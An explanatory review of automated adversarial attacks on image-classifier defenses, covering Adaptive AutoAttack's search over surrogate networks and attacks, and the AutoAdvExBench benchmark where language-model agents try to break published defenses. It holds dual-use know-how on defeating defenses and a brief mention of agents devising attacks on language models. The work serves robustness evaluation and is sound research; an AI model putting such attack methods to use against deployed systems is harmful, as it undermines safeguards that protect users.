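*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presented Adaptive AutoAttack, a program that chooses which components of a defended network to remove or replace. AutoAttack leaves that choice to the evaluator. Adaptive AutoAttack represents the network as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a convolution or a JPEG filter, and the arrows between nodes show where each operation gets its input. The graph includes both the forward and backward computations, so the program can edit them separately.

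The program can delete any operation whose output has the same dimensions as its input. A JPEG filter takes in the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and returns 3,072, so the program can delete it. It can't delete thermometer encoding, whose output is larger than its input. The rule only guarantees that the remaining network will run, so the program has to test whether the candidates still fool the full defense.

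The other possible edit is BPDA, which keeps an operation in the forward pass and replaces its derivative. The program has three stand-ins to choose from:

- the identity;
- a convolution with a 1×1 window, which computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the color values of the same input pixel;
- two convolutional layers with a ReLU between them, a function that sets negative values to zero.

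The program trains the two convolutional stand-ins to imitate the real operation.

The search begins by testing these edits with one default attack, AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD. It tries BPDA everywhere it is possible, then tries deleting each layer that can be removed. It keeps the surrogate whose candidates do best against the full defense. Trying every option is practical because this stage takes only a small part of the total running time.

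The program then searches for the best attack on that surrogate. It can choose from eight attack algorithms, including PGD, FAB, Square and the gradient estimator NES, and five losses, such as cross-entropy and logit matching. It also sets the number of steps and random draws, whether to aim at a particular wrong label, and whether the loss uses logits or probabilities. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so the program uses a statistical model to choose new settings based on those that have scored well so far.

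Testing even 64 proposals on a full dataset would take a long time, so the program first tests them on 100 images and keeps the best 16. It tests those on 200 images and keeps 4, then tests the 4 on 400 images and keeps the best one. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 for running all 64 proposals on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The program then sets aside the images on which the chosen attack succeeds and searches for a second attack on the rest, and then a third.

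Choosing the surrogate before the loss saves time, but the program may reject an edit that works only with a particular loss, because the first stage tries only cross-entropy. For example, removing the softmax from a distilled network helps only if the new loss ignores labels that have no chance of becoming the top prediction.

### Results on 24 defenses

Yao and colleagues compared their program with AutoAttack on 24 defended CIFAR-10 networks. They added BPDA to AutoAttack for networks with non-differentiable components, since its gradient attacks would otherwise have failed outright. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for some of these networks.

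| Defense | ε | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 |
| k-winners-take-all | 4/255 | 19.82 | 11.11 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 64.91 | 63.56 |
| The same, with up to 30 seconds per image | 4/255 | 64.91 | 17.70 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 0.03 | 77.64 | 39.54 |
| The same, with eight attacks in sequence | 0.03 | 77.64 | 26.87 |
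| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 8/255 | 6.25 | 3.07 |
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 8/255 | 62.80 | 62.79 |

The program found between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of the defenses. The two largest gains needed a bigger budget than the rest. Under the normal budget, the program combined three attacks, each of which could spend 0.5 to 3 seconds on an image. With those settings, it gained at least 3 points over AutoAttack on nine defenses, and the largest gain was 38.1 points.

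The time limit matters most for the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network. The attack that works on it, NES, needs thousands of evaluations to estimate a single gradient, and the program gives any attack that runs out of time the worst possible score. The 63.56% alone would have made the network look like one of the most robust in the study.

The program changed the measured accuracy of the five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench by at most 0.08 points, and every attack that mattered was a variation of AutoAttack's own PGD. These networks have no added component, so there is nothing to remove or replace.

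Yao and colleagues also report that on the other 14 defenses their attacks were typically twice as fast as AutoAttack. That comparison excludes the time spent searching for each attack, and with that time included, their program took longer than AutoAttack on all 24 defenses. The speed is an advantage only if an evaluator wants to reuse the attack, for instance on later versions of the same defense.

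### JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid

One of the tests shows very clearly how the treatment of a component can create robustness on paper. The researchers added two components to existing networks, JPEG compression in front and a reverse sigmoid behind. Lee, Edwards and colleagues had proposed the reverse sigmoid in 2018 to stop people from copying a model by collecting its answers. It changes each probability $p$ to

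$$r(p) = p - \beta\left[\sigma\!\left(\gamma\,\sigma^{-1}(p)\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here $\sigma$ is the ordinary sigmoid, $\sigma^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Take a network with two labels, $\beta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. A probability of 0.97 comes out as 0.85, but a probability of 0.999 comes out as 0.79. In that range the output falls as the network's confidence rises, so an attack that follows the exact derivative makes the network more confident in the correct label. The larger of the two probabilities stays larger throughout, so the label never changes.

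The table gives robust accuracy in percent at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for two base networks, alone and with added components. The weak network is a classifier also trained as a generative model, and the strong one is adversarially trained.

| Network | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak base network | 5.15 | 5.16 |
| + JPEG and reverse sigmoid | 15.27 | 5.24 |
| + random rotation | 22.29 | 13.45 |
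| Strong base network | 60.04 | 60.01 |
| + JPEG and reverse sigmoid | 60.72 | 60.04 |
| + random rotation | 49.53 | 41.99 |

Under AutoAttack, JPEG and the reverse sigmoid seem to triple the weak network's robust accuracy. When the program removed both from the surrogate and tested the candidates on the full defense, robust accuracy was 5.24%. This is an upper bound on the defense's true robust accuracy, so the two components can't have added more than 5.24 points, even if the base network's true robust accuracy is zero. The best estimate of the gain is 0.08 points, or about 8 images in 10,000.

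AutoAttack already had BPDA for the JPEG filter, so a blocked gradient doesn't explain its poor result. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to removing the reverse sigmoid. The reverse sigmoid is differentiable, and AutoAttack doesn't check whether its derivative is misleading.

On the strong network, the same two components skewed AutoAttack's estimate by less than a point. This may be because adversarially trained networks tend to be underconfident, as Croce and colleagues found, so their probabilities may seldom reach the range where the reverse sigmoid flips the gradient.

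How the program attacked the strong network is unclear. The main text of Yao and colleagues' paper lists the network (as C20) among the defenses for which removing the components gave better gradients, but the appendix records that the program kept both components and used the identity for JPEG. The 60.04% holds either way, because the program scored the candidates on the full defense, but it can't count as evidence for removal.

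Random rotation lowered the strong network's robust accuracy by 18 points but still appeared to raise the weak network's by 8. According to the appendix, the program left the rotation in place both times. It is impossible to tell from the table whether an attack with less gradient noise would have erased the 8-point gain.

### Comparing the stand-ins

Yao and colleagues also tested the three stand-ins separately, with 50 steps of cross-entropy PGD. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. All three JPEG networks also have a reverse sigmoid.

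| Backward pass | Thermometer encoding | JPEG, first network | JPEG, strong network | JPEG, weak network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 18.5 | 9.6 | 70.5 | 84.0 |
| 1×1 convolution | 8.9 | 10.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 |
| Two layers with ReLU | 3.7 | 14.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 |

For thermometer encoding, the two-layer network worked far better than the identity. Each entry of the code changes only when the pixel value is near that entry's threshold. A 1×1 convolution has the same slope everywhere, but a ReLU lets the slope vary with the pixel value, so the two-layer network can approximate the code more closely.

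For JPEG, by contrast, the identity works better than the trained stand-ins. It already approximates the filter well, and the researchers suggest that the trained stand-ins overfitted to limited data. Sitawarin and colleagues had also found trained stand-ins worse than the identity for random transformations. The differences for JPEG are small, however, and the last column hardly tests the stand-ins. With both components removed from the surrogate, the full defense keeps about 5%, roughly the same as the weak network alone. The defense probably keeps 84% to 86% here because the reverse sigmoid was still reversing the gradient, whatever replaced JPEG, so an evaluator would have needed to address the reverse sigmoid instead of trying new stand-ins for the filter.

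### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

A year earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had drawn the opposite lesson from attacking thirteen defenses. Their main message was that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defense. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

Two of the thirteen defenses allow a direct comparison between the handmade attacks and the program's. Against the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the handmade attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Yao and colleagues removed NES, which was known to work, from their program's options to see whether it could find another effective attack, and the one it found reduced accuracy to 2.31%. Against "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", the handmade attack reduced accuracy to 0% and the program's to 3.07%. The program had selected a fairly weak version of PGD,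 which evaded the detector because it didn't make the classifier overconfident. Scoring candidates on the full defense was enough to select this attack, without any prior information about the detector's weakness.

The program's results were more mixed against confidence-calibrated training. Stutz and colleagues, who designed the defense, had reduced its accuracy to 36.9% with their own attack and to 31.6% after adding gradient-free attacks. The program reduced accuracy to 39.54% with three attacks, slightly worse than the designers' results, and to 26.87% with eight, which was better.

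These results refute the strongest form of the claim, since a program did adapt attacks to particular defenses and came close to expert results. They don't refute the weaker claim that a program can't invent new kinds of attack. People wrote every part that the program combines, after studying earlier adaptive attacks, and Yao and colleagues say that automated methods at the time couldn't find truly new attacks. The program can't invent a smooth version of JPEG, rewrite Defense-GAN's search as a search over generated pictures, or identify that a detector checks only one label. If breaking a defense requires an idea that isn't among those parts, the search will overestimate the defense's robustness and give no warning.

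### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can write new code, so it isn't confined to such a list. It reads files, runs programs and uses the results to choose its next action. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents could break published defenses without help.

AutoAdvExBench contains 51 defense implementations from 46 papers and 24 from a Google self-study course, which has clean, short versions of defenses from the literature. The 46 papers are those whose defenses could be run, out of 211 varied defenses with public code selected from more than 600,000 papers. The agent gets the defense's code, a correct way to run it, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the limit. The attack succeeds if it reduces the full defense's accuracy to less than half its original level.

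General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore split the work into four stages: run the defense, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend that to an iterative attack. The table shows how many of the 51 published implementations each model got through.

| Stage completed | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
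| Defense runs | 12 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack works | 6 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterative attack works | 5 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 implementations, and half of those failures came before the attack involved gradients. Many defenses altered the input with ordinary Python code that the agent couldn't convert into a usable form. With some randomized defenses, the agent produced a correct version but failed to identify it as correct, because the outputs differed from one run to the next. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, whose functions the models repeatedly used incorrectly.

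The other 20 failures involved how the agent handled components. In nine cases, it found no way to differentiate through the defense, nearly always because a component had no obvious smooth version. In nine more, it obtained a gradient that wasn't useful. For one defense, it wrapped the blocked operation in a BPDA-style replacement whose derivative was the sum of the input pixels. That code runs without an error and returns nonzero values, but they are unrelated to the component. When the gradient was masked, the agent never found the right fix. The counts for the middle stages are approximate because Carlini and colleagues had to judge what made a gradient useful.

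The same agents did much better on the course versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of those 24 (75%), but only 6 of the 51 published implementations (about 12%, though the paper gives 13% and one of its figure captions gives 9 of 51). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer course versions (13) but more published implementations (11). Success on the tidy course versions was therefore a poor guide to which model would be more useful on real research code.

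Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published an updated version in July 2025 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4. The model broke 79% of the course versions and 30% of the published ones. The figures rose to 87% and 37% when a success by any agent counted.

The agents' 37% success rate may understate the share of breakable defenses they broke, because some of the 51 defenses use adversarial training and may be robust enough that no attack can bring them below half their original accuracy. If a network labels 85% of ordinary images correctly and truly keeps 50% under attack, for example, even a perfect agent would fail on it. Nobody knows how many of the 51 are like this. The criterion is also lenient in one respect, because a defense that falls from 90% to 44% counts as broken even though a better attack might have reached zero.

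Another concern is that the models' training data may have included published attacks on these defenses. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving the agent the paper that had broken a defense did not noticeably raise its success rate. They also warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings for them, so a success on the benchmark does not definitively break the original defense.

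All of these figures come from models that are more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since. The project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there seems to be no published run of a 2026 model on the same defenses. The nearest recent evidence is about attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. That weakens the view that only people can devise new attacks, but it doesn't show how well a current agent would handle a masked gradient in someone else's image classifier.
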